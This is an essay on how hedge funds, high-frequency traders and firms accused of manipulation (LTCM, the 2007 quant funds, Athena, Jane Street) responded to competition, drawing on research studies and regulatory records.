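The Working Group described LTCM as betting that gaps would narrow from "historically high levels". This fits poorly with the claim that funds drift toward riskier strategies when easy profits run out, because a wide gap is a large opportunity. Competition may have reduced the fund's profits in 1997, but by the time it failed, its trades looked more attractive on paper than they had for years.

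### The quantitative funds of August 2007

The second case has better numbers, but they come from a simulation. Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' trades, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007* they studied a simple strategy that resembles what many of the funds did. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better, in proportion to the difference. Suppose the average share was flat yesterday, share A rose 3% and share B fell 3%. The strategy sells A short and buys the same amount of B. If A then falls 1% and B rises 1%, it gains on both, whatever the overall market does.

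Khandani and Lo applied the rule to thousands of American shares. It earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 1.17% in 1996 and 0.88% in 1997. No fund could have earned that much, because the figures leave out trading costs and the strategy requires trading almost every share every day, so the decline is more informative than the level. Khandani and Lo also calculated the leverage a fund would have needed to match the 1998 return in each later year. They counted long and short positions together, so a fund with $100 of capital, $100 of long positions and $100 of short positions has leverage of 2 to 1.

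| Year | Average daily return | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 1999 | 0.44% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 2001 | 0.31% | 3.6 to 1 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2003 | 0.21% | 5.5 to 1 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 to 1 |
| 2005 | 0.26% | 4.4 to 1 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 to 1 |
| 2007 (to August) | 0.13% | 9.0 to 1 |

Profits clearly fell first. Money in the relevant types of fund grew over the same period, to more than $160 billion at the start of 2007, so competition is a plausible cause. Better trading technology, smaller price increments on the exchanges and calmer markets also helped lower profits.

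Calmer markets also justify some of the extra leverage. The standard deviation of the strategy's daily return, a measure of how widely it swings, fell from 0.84% in 1998 to 0.52% in 2006. A fund could therefore have raised its leverage from 2 to about 3.2 without larger swings. Earning the old return required leverage of 7.8, which would have made the swings about 2.4 times as large as in 1998.

The last column shows only what funds would have needed, and nobody observed what they did. Khandani and Lo wrote that managers had typically added leverage to keep returns at the level investors expected. This is plausible, but they also stressed that their evidence was indirect and asked readers to be sceptical. A simulated strategy also can't show whether old funds borrowed more or new funds that borrowed more took their place.

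In the second week of August 2007, the strategy broke down for three days:

| Day | Return at 2 to 1 | Return at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, August 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

With leverage of 8 to 1, a fund that closed its positions on Thursday night had lost about a quarter of its money since Monday, while one that held them until Friday night was down less than 2% for the week if daily returns are added, or 5.5% if they are compounded. Many real funds had cut their positions by then, as a precaution or because their lenders' limits forced them to, and missed part of the rebound. Newspapers reported that some of the industry's most consistently profitable funds lost between 5% and 30% that month.

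The wider market and other types of hedge fund provide an unusually good comparison group for a real market. On the Tuesday and Wednesday, the S&P 500 rose and no other type of hedge fund reported major losses, so a volatile market can't explain these losses. Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold a portfolio of this kind in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages, and had moved prices against everyone with similar holdings. The Friday rebound fits this explanation, since prices tend to move back when they changed only because someone needed cash.

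In a follow-up using records of individual transactions, Khandani and Lo (2011) found that the trouble arose because funds reduced their positions through July and early August, and because traders who normally take the other side of such sales withdrew from August 8. They traced a first burst of selling to between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on August 1.

By 2007 a number of the fastest funds had also added slower strategies so that they could invest more money, while many slower funds had added faster strategies in search of steadier returns. Neither change looks like a gamble, but as a result, more funds that had once held different shares owned the same ones when the selling began.

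Computers picked the shares in these funds, but people decided how much to borrow and, in many cases, when to sell. The same was true of LTCM, so neither case shows a program taking more risk as its profits shrink.

### When rivals' selling is the risk

A fund can become riskier without borrowing more or trading anything new. Suppose ten funds each have capital of 5, own 100 of the older Treasury bond and are short 100 of the newer one. One fund loses money on something unrelated and has to raise cash, so it sells the older bond and buys back the newer one. This widens the price gap between the bonds from 0.50 to 1.50, and the other nine funds each lose 1, a fifth of their capital. Lenders ask some of them for more collateral, so they sell too, and the gap widens again.

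One of the nine may have held exactly this position, with exactly this leverage, since before it had rivals. Its trade is now more dangerous because others hold it too. MacKenzie explains the events of 1998 in a similar way. LTCM and its imitators had built up overlapping positions, and when traders with losses in Russia sold their other holdings, they caused losses for everyone who held the same assets. On this view, LTCM's leverage explains why it was vulnerable, but not why so many prices moved against it together.

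The simulated share strategy allows a rough comparison between 1998 and 2007. Using the same rule both times, it lost little in the turmoil of August 1998 but heavily in August 2007. Khandani and Lo suggested that by 2007 more money was invested in such strategies, they used more leverage, and more firms ran share trading alongside bond and credit trading, so that a loss in one led to sales in the other.

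Why don't funds see the crowd and leave? Stein (2009), in *Presidential Address*, a lecture to the American Finance Association, pointed out that a trader often can't tell how many others are entering the same trade. The problem is worst for what Stein called "unanchored" strategies, in which no independent estimate of value tells a trader when to stop. The Treasury trade has an anchor of a sort. When the gap is down to 0.05, anyone can see that little profit is left. A fund that buys shares because they have been rising has nothing similar to look at, since the rise may be good news or may just be other funds doing the same thing a week earlier. (Even in the Treasury trade, the gap reveals only how much profit is left and not how many holders would have to sell in a panic.)

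*Trading in Crowded Markets* (2025) builds on Stein's point and starts from the observation that managers who try to be different often still rely on correlated signals. AI agents that share an underlying model could have the same problem.

Stein also argues that funds can together take on too much leverage even when each fund's borrowing makes sense for that fund. Each fund chooses how much to borrow by weighing its own gains and losses. In the example with ten funds, the forced sale costs the other nine a total of 9, but the fund that sold had no reason to count that cost when it decided to borrow.

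The amount of damage crowding does is still open to dispute. Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke measured crowding in momentum strategies, which buy recent winners and sell recent losers, using institutions' filings of the shares they own. When more institutions than expected followed the strategy, its later returns were lower, as the crowding argument predicts. But crowded periods were less volatile, and unexpected crowding did not explain the strategy's occasional crashes. Professionals may anticipate danger and stay away. However, the filings leave out short positions and borrowing, and borrowing turned price movements into forced sales in 1998 and 2007.

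### Funds that shrank or closed

Well-known cases will overstate how often hedge funds respond to competition by taking more risk. LTCM is famous because its collapse nearly bankrupted its lenders, but a fund that returns its investors' money and closes when its trades become less profitable doesn't prompt a government inquiry.

According to the Working Group's figures, only 58% of the 397 hedge funds operating in December 1994 were still going at the end of 1998. The survival rate was 64% among market-neutral funds, the group closest to arbitrage. It was lowest, at 35%, among global macro funds, which made outright bets on economic trends. Failing funds usually closed before their value reached zero, so most of these exits were not spectacular. The figures don't show why each fund closed, and some must have closed because of bad bets rather than thin profits.

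If LTCM had cut its positions by the same 36% as its capital, it would have held about $83 billion of assets, and its leverage would have stayed near 17 to 1. If it had kept both its positions and the $2.7 billion of capital, the same losses would have left it with about $5 billion at the end of August 1998 instead of $2.3 billion.

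## High-frequency traders on the Stockholm exchange, 2009

At LTCM and the share-trading funds of 2007, people decided how much to borrow. High-frequency trading firms use programs to make each trade because opportunities disappear before a person could react. People still write the programs and set their limits. Several international high-frequency firms began trading Swedish shares in 2009, and the exchange's records identify each of them, so researchers can compare how these firms traded a share when only one of them was active in it with how they traded it when they had a rival.

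### Market making and sniping

A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. Suppose a share is worth 100. The market maker bids 99.99 and asks 100.01, so the bid-ask spread is 0.02. An investor in a hurry to sell gets 99.99, and one in a hurry to buy pays 100.01. The market maker earns 0.01 on each trade, as long as the share is still worth 100.

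Then news raises the share's value to 100.06. The market maker's program tries to cancel its offer to sell at 100.01, while other firms' programs race to accept it. If a firm accepts it before the cancellation, that firm gains 0.05 at the market maker's expense. Taking a rival's out-of-date quote is called sniping.

Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), worked out how sniping affects the spread. Suppose that in an average hour 50 investors trade at the market maker's prices, and news moves the share's value ten times, by 0.06 each time. One of *n* equally fast firms makes the market and the rest snipe.

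- Investors pay the market maker 50 × 0.01 = 0.50.
- The ten races are worth 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 in total. The market maker loses a share (*n* − 1)/*n* of them, so it keeps 0.50/*n*.
- Each sniper wins 1/*n* of the races, so it also earns 0.50/*n*.

With two firms each earns 0.25, and with ten each earns 0.05, before the cost of equipment. At this spread no firm has a reason to change jobs. If the spread were narrower, the market maker would do better as a sniper, and if it were wider, a sniper would do better by undercutting the market maker's prices. The spread therefore settles where

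investors' trades × half the spread = news events × (size of the price jump − half the spread).

The number of firms does not appear in this condition. The model therefore predicts that the spread widens to cover the cost of sniping when a second fast firm arrives, then stays the same as more arrive. A lone fast firm can quote a narrower spread because nobody can snipe it. *Need for Speed?* (Menkveld and Zoican, 2017) models the same contest but predicts that the spread keeps widening as more high-frequency traders arrive.

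As in the drift claim, more competition in these models lowers each firm's profit and increases sniping. But firms don't snipe out of desperation, because sniping earns exactly as much as market making. Sniping also carries little price risk, because the sniper pays 100.01 for something already worth 100.06.

### The Swedish records

In *Competition among High-Frequency Traders, and Market Quality*, Breckenfelder (2019) tested these predictions with every trade in the 30 shares of Stockholm's main index from June 2009 to January 2010. Nearly all trading in those shares took place on one exchange, so a high-frequency firm that appeared to be the only one trading a share really was the only one. These firms typically made about 270 trades a day in each share and ended the day holding almost nothing. Breckenfelder counted a share as competitive on any day when at least two of them traded it.

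One comparison used 228 occasions when a share went from one high-frequency trader to two or more, or back to one. Breckenfelder followed each share for up to three days before and after the change and compared it with shares that had only one such trader at the time.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of competition from the effect of more high-frequency trading. Such trading usually increases when a second firm arrives, and earlier research had found that more of it tends to make markets better for investors. A rule change helped separate the two effects. On October 26, 2009, the exchange reduced the tick, or minimum price step, for most but not all of the 30 shares.

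A tick matters in proportion to the share's price. A share at 120 kronor kept its tick of 0.10. For a share at 60 kronor, a cut from 0.10 to 0.05 would take the tick from about 17 basis points of the price to 8 (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). For a share at 250 kronor, a cut from 0.25 to 0.10 would take it from 10 basis points to 4. Before the reform, no share in the index had a tick below about 6 basis points. The shares therefore fell into three groups:

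| Group | Tick relative to price | High-frequency share of trading | New high-frequency rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |
| 2 | Fell, but stayed above 6 basis points | About 8% to 16% | None |
| 3 | Fell to between 3 and 6 basis points | About 8% to 24% | Yes |

In *How does competition among high-frequency traders affect market liquidity?*, a summary for general readers, Breckenfelder (2020) explains why Group 2 attracted no newcomers. A firm willing to trade at ticks of that size could already have done so in other Swedish shares. The firms already in Group 2 traded more. Group 2 therefore shows the effect of more high-frequency trading without more competition, and any further change in Group 3 can be attributed to the new rivals.

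The separation is imperfect because high-frequency trading tripled in Group 3 but only doubled in Group 2, and Group 3 ended up with smaller ticks. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from the extra trading or the smaller ticks.

### What changed when a rival arrived

The two comparisons agree about the direction of the effects, but not always about their size:

| Measure | Change when rivals competed | Group 3 compared with Group 2 |
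|---|---|---|
| Speculative share of high-frequency trading | Up 12 points, from 29% to 41% | Up about 4 points |
| Price movement per krona traded | Up 18% | Up about 15% |
| Price impact of net buying or selling | Up 23% | Up about 21% |
| Other traders' volume in orders the market could not fill completely | Up 4 points, from 32% to 36% | Up about 5 points |
| Volatility over five minutes | Up 9% | Up about 15% |
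| Volatility from day to day | No significant change | No significant change |

In the first comparison the bid-ask spread also widened by 5%, or about 1 basis point. Competing firms were on the same side of the market, both buying or both selling, in about 70% of five-minute periods. Two traders choosing sides at random would agree half the time, so the firms' strategies seem to have been similar but not identical.

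Measured by price impact, investors in Group 3 shares ended up roughly where they had started. More high-frequency trading without more rivals lowered price impact by about 17%, which nearly cancels the 21% that competition added. These investors still missed an improvement that investors in Group 2 received.

The rise from 29% to 41% is the best-known result, but evidence from the tick reform supports a much smaller increase. The journal version, *Competition among High-Frequency Traders, and Market Quality* (Breckenfelder, 2024), still concludes that competition increases speculative trading and harms liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price.

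### What "speculative" means in these figures

Breckenfelder classed a purchase as speculative if the share's price had risen over the previous five minutes and fell over the next five. A sale was speculative if the price had fallen and then rose. Suppose a price climbs from 100 to 100.10, a firm buys, and five minutes later the price is 100.04. The reversal suggests that no lasting news caused the rise, so the firm was adding to a temporary swing, whereas a market maker would have sold.

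This differs from sniping. In the earlier example, the sniper buys when the news arrives, before the price has moved, and the new price lasts, so the trade would normally not count as speculative. A second set of measures, based on whether firms buy while prices rise and sell while prices fall, should capture more sniping. These measures more than doubled under competition in both comparisons.

The definition also doesn't show that the firms took more risk. A firm that bought at 100.10 and held for five minutes would have lost 0.06, but one that sold after ten seconds may have made a profit. The study has no data on profits or on how widely each firm's results varied. The firms still closed most positions by evening, and the definition doesn't involve breaking any rules. The evidence of greater risk concerns other people, who faced higher trading costs and sharper price swings within the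 day.

The measure could rise even if no firm changed its program. If two programs both buy when prices rise, they push the price up further than one would, and it then has further to fall. As a result, more of their ordinary trades meet the definition. A hedge fund's unchanged position became more dangerous for the same reason once others held it too.

### Did the same firms change?

Breckenfelder's study is more informative about adaptation than the hedge fund cases. The 12-point rise in speculative trading was about the same after Breckenfelder adjusted for each firm's usual way of trading. If speculators had merely joined market makers who carried on as before, that adjustment should have removed most of the rise. Speculative trading also fell about as much when a rival left as it rose when one arrived.

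The change was quick and reversible. The periods Breckenfelder compared lasted 4.3 days on average, and 29% of firms' trades were already speculative when they had no competitors in a stock. The firms seem to have changed how much they used each of two existing strategies, rather than adopting a new one because an old one had failed.

Causation may also run partly the other way. Before Breckenfelder matched similar shares, the level of speculative trading helped predict which shares would have competing firms the next day. A firm might enter a share because it noticed price swings that its program can exploit. The results were similar when Breckenfelder compared only shares with similar chances of attracting a rival, though matching can't account for reasons for entering a share that are missing from the data.

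The largest gap in the evidence is that the Swedish study cannot show whether profits from safe strategies fell before traders turned to riskier ones, as the drift claim requires. The theory doesn't require such a fall, since a second fast firm would snipe stale quotes from its first day.

Better evidence that sniping itself hurts market makers comes from the weeks after Breckenfelder's data end. On February 8, 2010, the same exchange group cut its order-handling time from 2.5 milliseconds to 0.25 and let firms place their computers beside its own. The 2014 version of Menkveld and Zoican's *Need for Speed?* found that high-frequency market makers' losses from prices moving against them after a trade then rose by 2.11 basis points, from 0.39. The spread that investors actually paid these firms rose by 32%. The cause here was faster technology rather than a new rival. The 2017 version is more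 cautious about the net effect of speed, which can go either way because a faster exchange also helps market makers cancel old quotes in time.

### A Canadian exchange where spreads narrowed

Brogaard and Garriott (2019), in *High-Frequency Trading Competition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about investors. They studied Alpha, a Canadian exchange that opened in November 2008 with no high-frequency traders. Over the next four years, 11 arrived and began trading different shares on different dates. They followed 279 shares and compared each one that gained a high-frequency trader with a similar Alpha share that had not gained one around the same time.

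At first, spreads on Alpha were much wider than on the larger Toronto Stock Exchange. They narrowed as a second and a third high-frequency firm began trading a share, and were similar to Toronto's after a fourth joined. Other traders' costs fell when the newcomer was passive, meaning it mostly posted quotes and waited. Brogaard and Garriott found no identifiable harm when the newcomer was aggressive, meaning it mostly accepted other firms' quotes.

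An earlier version of the study, *High-Frequency Trading Competition* (Brogaard, Garriott and Pomeranets, 2014), also shows how the established firms responded. It used looser tests of what counts as a high-frequency firm, which 17 firms passed, and examined 240 of their entries into about 100 large Canadian shares. When a passive rival arrived, the best spread that established firms offered narrowed by about 0.8 basis points on average, from roughly 4.5. They lost trading volume to the newcomers, and their revenue per dollar traded appeared to fall, although the revenue figures were too noisy for the fall to be statistically significant. They still made money on average, and seem to have accepted a lower return, which is one way to respond to competition without gambling.

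Yet the newcomers themselves became more aggressive as the market filled up:

| High-frequency firms already trading the share | Newcomer's share of all trading | Newcomer's trades that were passive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.9% | 70% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 70% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 67% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 52% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 51% |
| 6 or more | 1.5% | 30% |

This is the closest the Canadian data come to supporting the drift claim. New firms were more likely to take quotes when other firms were already posting them. This looks more like selection than adaptation, because the mix of strategies changed through which firms entered and which roles they took when they did. However, the same firm could be passive in one share and aggressive in another, so some firms may have chosen their role to suit the competition. The most crowded shares also differed in size and in when firms arrived, which may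 explain part of the pattern.

### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about data. The Swedish exchange identified high-frequency firms by name, whereas Brogaard and Garriott inferred which firms were high-frequency from how often they switched between buying and selling and how little they held overnight. Breckenfelder also objects that Alpha handled only 7% to 18% of trading in Canadian shares. A firm with no rival on Alpha may have faced several in Toronto, so a new arrival on Alpha may have added less competition than it seems. Brogaard and Garriott defend looking at one exchange by arguing that trading takes place on a particular platform.

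The studies also cover entry over different periods. Brogaard and Garriott counted a firm only if it kept trading the share for three months, while Breckenfelder's comparisons lasted days. A firm that plans to keep trading a share has more reason to invest in market making than one that trades it briefly to profit from a price swing.

The two markets' starting points probably matter most. In the models of sniping, the first market maker already charges the lowest spread it can afford, so another can add only sniping. That assumption fails on a new exchange with wide spreads. Brogaard and Garriott think their results fit a market in which each firm will supply only a limited quantity at a given price. Suppose each market maker is comfortable buying at most 200 shares. An investor selling 600 then needs three of them, even if all three quote the same price. Stockholm was an established exchange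 with fairly narrow spreads, so it had less to gain from another market maker. Competition may help investors while market makers are scarce and hurt them once there are plenty, though neither study followed one market through both stages.

In *The Competitive Landscape of High-Frequency Trading Firms* (2018), Ekkehart Boehmer, Dan Li and Gideon Saar used correlations between firms' trades to infer their secret strategies. They found three main types: market making, arbitrage between exchanges and short-term bets on price direction. On this view, a new market maker competes mainly with other market makers, so a count of all high-frequency firms combines several separate competitions. In contrast to the Swedish results, they found that a share's short-term volatility was lower when firms' strategies were more alike. Breckenfelder replies that a correlation between strategies can't be used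 to distinguish more competition from more high-frequency trading. Specialisation would also make adaptation harder to detect, since a market can become more speculative if one kind of specialist grows faster than another.

### Trading in batches

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in order of arrival, so a trader who is a microsecond faster takes the whole profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed to remove this race with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price.

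Suppose news raises the share's value from 100 to 100.06 40 milliseconds into the interval. The market maker has 60 milliseconds left to withdraw its old offer, far more than its program needs. If it fails to do so, several snipers bid for the same shares in the same auction. Arriving first doesn't help them, so they have to outbid one another. This pushes the price towards 100.06, so the snipers gain little and the market maker loses little.

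Other models suggest that batch auctions can backfire. *Discrete or continuous trading?* (Haas and Zoican, 2016) models market makers who supply more shares in batch auctions, and some of their quotes become stale when an auction takes place before a firm has processed the news. Snipers then have more shares to take at stale prices, and the spread can widen, except when auctions are especially frequent or rare. *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2020) points out that if auctions follow one another too quickly, only one fast firm may reach a given auction with the news, so it has no one to bid against and can keep the profit.

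There is little evidence on batch auctions from real exchanges. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimate that eliminating these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, but they calculated this from existing markets rather than a trial of batch auctions. Some European platforms run short auctions alongside ordinary trading, so firms can still race elsewhere. Taiwan's stock exchange had long matched orders in batches several seconds apart, but switched to continuous trading in 2020. In 2015, Alpha instead introduced a brief delay on some orders. According to a Bank of Canada study that Breckenfelder cites, high-frequency firms' share of trading on Alpha fell and market quality there improved.

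### Profits since 2009

High-frequency firms accounted for more than 60% of American share trading at their peak in 2009 and about half by 2017. Their revenue from American shares fell much further, from $7.2 billion in 2009 to less than $1 billion in 2017, according to estimates by the research firm TABB Group. Competition was one cause, along with calmer markets and the rising price of data and fast connections.

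Firms responded partly by merging. Getco, one of the largest, combined with Knight Capital in 2013, and Virtu bought the merged company in 2017. There is little sign that Virtu had turned to riskier trading as the industry's revenue shrank. In 2014, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that it had lost money on only one of its previous 1,238 trading days.

Competition also didn't reduce every firm's profit to zero, as it would if all were equally fast. Matthew Baron and colleagues, who studied Swedish shares in the years after Breckenfelder's data, found that firms' speed relative to their rivals explained much of the difference in their trading performance. Firms that moved up the speed ranking after the exchange improved its technology then performed better. A newcomer slightly slower than the leaders may therefore find no safe profit, while the leaders still earn plenty.

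The largest electronic trading firms have since become far more profitable. In 2024 Citadel Securities had net trading revenue of about $9.7 billion and Jane Street about $20.5 billion, and Jane Street earned more than that in the first nine months of 2025 alone. These totals can't be compared directly with TABB's because they cover bonds, options and other markets around the world. They also include revenue from positions held for days or longer, which carry more inventory risk than trades that last seconds. But this longer-term trading grew during years of record revenue, when the firms had more capital to invest, so a shortage of profits doesn't explain the growth well.

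## Trading firms accused of manipulation: Athena and Jane Street

The Swedish and Canadian studies looked at ordinary trading, but regulators have also accused some automated trading firms of manipulation. If the drift claim explains these cases, the alleged manipulation should have begun after the firms' honest profits shrank. Two cases have enough known dates to test this. Athena Capital Research, a small New York firm, settled with the American regulator in 2014. Jane Street was still contesting an Indian regulator's allegations in late 2026.

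### Spoofing and marking the close

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone accepts them. The large buy orders in the earlier example of manipulation were of this kind, and they misled other traders into pushing up the price.

Marking the close relies on real trades. A trader buys or sells heavily just before the market closes to move the closing price, usually because the trader holds something else whose payout depends on that price. Suppose a share trades at 100, and a firm holds contracts on a million shares that pay any rise above 100 at the close. If the firm buys 20,000 shares in the last minute and pushes the price to 100.20, the contracts pay 200,000. The firm overpays for the shares by at most 0.20 each, or 4,000 in total. It profits because the contracts cover far more shares than it has to buy.

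Heavy trading near the close can be innocent, since an index fund may need to trade at the closing price. Whether it is manipulation depends on the trader's purpose, which regulators have to infer from the pattern of trades or from what employees wrote.

### Athena's last two seconds

Traders who want the official closing price send their orders to an auction that Nasdaq holds at the end of each day. Suppose those orders include 10,000 more shares to sell than to buy. Athena would offer to buy the extra 10,000 in the auction and sell 10,000 in ordinary trading beforehand, so that it ended up with no shares and, if all went well, a small profit. The trade-press article *Athena price manipulation fine highlights risks of HFT* described the strategy as legal.

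The US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2014), objected to how Athena carried it out. Athena's program, code-named Gravy, made many rapid trades in the final two seconds before the close. For example, if Athena sells ten lots of 1,000 shares at 20.00, 19.99 and so on down to 19.91, it receives an average of 19.955 per share. The auction price is usually close to the last price, so Athena buys the shares back at about 19.91 and gains about 0.045 per share. Its gain increases as its selling pushes the price further down.

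The SEC found that Athena did this on almost every trading day from June to December 2009, in thousands of stocks. In the last seconds of trading, Athena's trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected stocks. Athena paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC called it its first manipulation case against a high-frequency trader.

According to the SEC, Athena manipulated prices after it had beaten its rivals, which is evidence against the drift claim. Athena first worked to become the dominant firm, and sometimes the only one, trading the most attractive imbalances. It added programs called Collars to get its orders ahead of other traders', until the auction filled at least part of its orders more than 98% of the time. That reliability made Gravy practical, because a firm that sells shares in the last two seconds needs to be sure it can buy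 them back. Athena called its effect on prices "owning the game" in internal e-mails.

Competition may still have played a part earlier, since Athena would not have needed the Collars if nobody else had wanted the same trades. The SEC's summary does not give Athena's profits, but 2009 was a highly profitable year for high-frequency firms as a group, before their revenue from American shares fell.

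### What the Indian regulator alleges

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street of manipulation on July 3, 2025, in an interim order issued before it had finished its investigation. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) contains the order's text.

Most of the case concerns options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. A call option pays out if the index ends above a set level, called the strike, and a put option pays out if the index ends below it. SEBI looked most closely at January 17, 2024, when a batch of these options expired. It converted the options into equivalent amounts of shares and found that their turnover that day was 353 times the turnover in the 12 shares. A firm that could move the share prices could therefore profit in the much larger options market.

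The index opened about 3% lower that morning after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. By 11:47 a.m. Jane Street had bought ₹43.7 billion of the bank shares and their futures, more than any other trader. (₹1 billion was worth about $12 million when SEBI issued its order.) Over the same period, it sold calls and bought puts that together amounted to a bet of ₹321 billion on a fall in the index. In the afternoon it sold all the shares and futures it had bought, and more, and the index closed near its low for the day. Jane Street lost ₹0.6 billion on the shares and futures and made ₹7.3 billion on the options.

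SEBI alleges that the morning purchases held the index up so that Jane Street could sell calls at high prices and buy puts at low ones. It alleges that the afternoon sales then pushed the index down so that these positions would make money, and that the same pattern occurred on 14 other days. SEBI also alleges that Jane Street marked the close on six further days, trading heavily in the last hour or two to move an index in favour of options it already held.

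SEBI put the total unlawful gains over the 21 days at ₹48.4 billion. Fortune (2025) converted this to $570 million and reported that Jane Street had made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years.

### Jane Street's defence

Jane Street denies manipulation and has described the trades as ordinary index arbitrage. Prices in SEBI's order support part of this explanation. Selling a call and buying a put with the same strike works like selling the index itself, at a price equal to the strike plus the price of the call minus the price of the put. At the end of the first minute of trading on January 17, the call with a strike of 47,000 cost 479.90 and the put cost 144.90. A trader could therefore, in effect, sell the index at 47,000 + 479.90 − 144.90 = 47,335, while the index calculated from the shares stood at only 46,814. The gap closed over the next few minutes:

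| Time | Index implied by the options | Index calculated from the shares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 47,335 | 46,814 | 521 |
| 9:16 | 47,180 | 46,879 | 300 |
| 9:18 | 47,178 | 47,060 | 118 |
| 9:20 | 47,237 | 47,144 | 93 |
| 9:22 | 47,187 | 47,177 | 10 |

So there was an opportunity for arbitrage, and Jane Street made the trades needed to take it, buying shares and betting against the index through options. But the amounts are harder to explain, because the two sides of an arbitrage should be about equal. According to SEBI, in those eight minutes Jane Street bought ₹5.7 billion of shares and futures in the six largest banks and took an options position worth ₹87.5 billion, 15 times as much. Most of the position was a directional bet, which is lawful unless Jane Street was also moving the index to make the bet profitable.

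Jane Street told SEBI in August 2024 that the share trades served to "remove unwanted delta". Delta measures how much an options position gains or loses when the index moves. Buying shares did offset some of what Jane Street would have lost if the index had risen. But on SEBI's figures, the bet on a fall kept growing until about 1:53 p.m., two hours after Jane Street began selling the shares. Hedging alone doesn't explain that well. The loss on the shares, which SEBI also treats as a sign of manipulation, is weak evidence because a hedge normally loses money when the position it protects does well.

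SEBI's measure of price impact is weak too. SEBI compared the price of each Jane Street trade with the previous traded price and added up the differences. For ICICI Bank's shares that morning, the total was +₹1,653, although the shares cost about ₹990 and ended the period ₹6 lower. Suppose a buyer pays ₹990.10, a seller then accepts ₹990.00, and this happens 1,000 times. The buyers' total is +₹100 and the sellers' is −₹100, even though the price ends where it started. The measure shows that Jane Street was willing to pay the asking price, as any impatient buyer would be.

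The size of the purchases is better evidence. Jane Street accounted for 15% to 25% of trading in every bank share it bought except HDFC Bank's, and the index rose by 600 points in the first eight minutes. But the options had already implied a higher level than the index reached in those eight minutes.

### The state of the case

SEBI barred Jane Street from Indian markets until it placed the ₹48.4 billion in escrow. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Jane Street did so on July 14, 2025, while keeping its right to challenge the order. A week later, SEBI confirmed in its *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) that the bar would lapse, but the instruction to refrain from manipulation remained in force.

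In its appeal to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, Jane Street argued in September 2026 that reviews by the National Stock Exchange and SEBI had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). It also asked for detailed order records, which SEBI said were unnecessary. The tribunal reserved its decision on that request on October 21, 2026 (Business Standard, 2026, *Jane Street appeal*). SEBI told the tribunal that it was still investigating, so the main allegation remained unproven.

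### When competition arrived

A lawsuit Jane Street filed in New York in April 2024 makes it possible to compare the timing of the alleged manipulation with the arrival of a rival. Jane Street accused the hedge fund Millennium and two of its own former traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, of stealing a secret trading strategy. The firm alleged in its *Amended Complaint* (2024) that it knew of no competitor with a comparable strategy until the two men left in February 2024. Its profits from the strategy had multiplied in the second half of 2023 and held up until mid-February. Jane Street said they then fell by 50% in March, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

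At a hearing that April, it emerged by accident that the strategy involved Indian options and had made $1 billion. SEBI began examining Jane Street after reading press reports about the suit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | Jane Street's profits from the strategy multiply, by its own account |
| August 31, 2023 to January 17, 2024 | Ten days of alleged manipulation, with alleged gains of ₹26.7 billion |
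| February 2024 | The two traders leave for Millennium |
| March 2024 | Jane Street's profits from the strategy fall by half, by its own account |
| March 6 to July 10, 2024 | Eight days of alleged manipulation, with alleged gains of ₹18.0 billion |
| April 2024 | Jane Street sues, and SEBI begins its examination |
| October 2024 | SEBI announces limits on expiry-day options trading |
| December 2024 | Jane Street and Millennium settle |
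| February 6, 2025 | The National Stock Exchange warns Jane Street, on SEBI's instructions |
| May 8 to 22, 2025 | Three days of alleged manipulation, with alleged gains of ₹3.7 billion |
| July 3, 2025 | SEBI issues its interim order |

The alleged manipulation began more than five months before the traders left, while Jane Street's profits were growing fast. Ten of the 21 days on SEBI's list, with 55% of the alleged gains, came before the new competition. The list contains about two days a month both before and after February 2024, and the average alleged gain per day fell slightly, from ₹2.7 billion to ₹2.3 billion.

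Schadewald said that he and Spottiswood could not have cost Jane Street the $150 million it claimed, because they had made only about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April. The defendants' lawyers later said that Jane Street's India options team had record results in the months after the two left (Bloomberg Law, *Jane Street’s India Profits Complicate Fight With Millennium*, 2024). The case settled, so no court decided who was right. But the drift claim fits neither account well. On Jane Street's account, the alleged manipulation started well before profits fell, and on the defendants' account, there may have been no lasting fall in profits for the firm to respond to.

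Jane Street may have had competition in India earlier than it knew. Millennium said it had traded there for years, after getting regulatory approval in 2016, according to another BNN Bloomberg report (2024). Even so, rivals had not yet used up the profits. Foreign funds and firms trading with algorithms made $7 billion in India in the year to March 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s Cash Machine Comes to Abrupt Halt in India* (2025).

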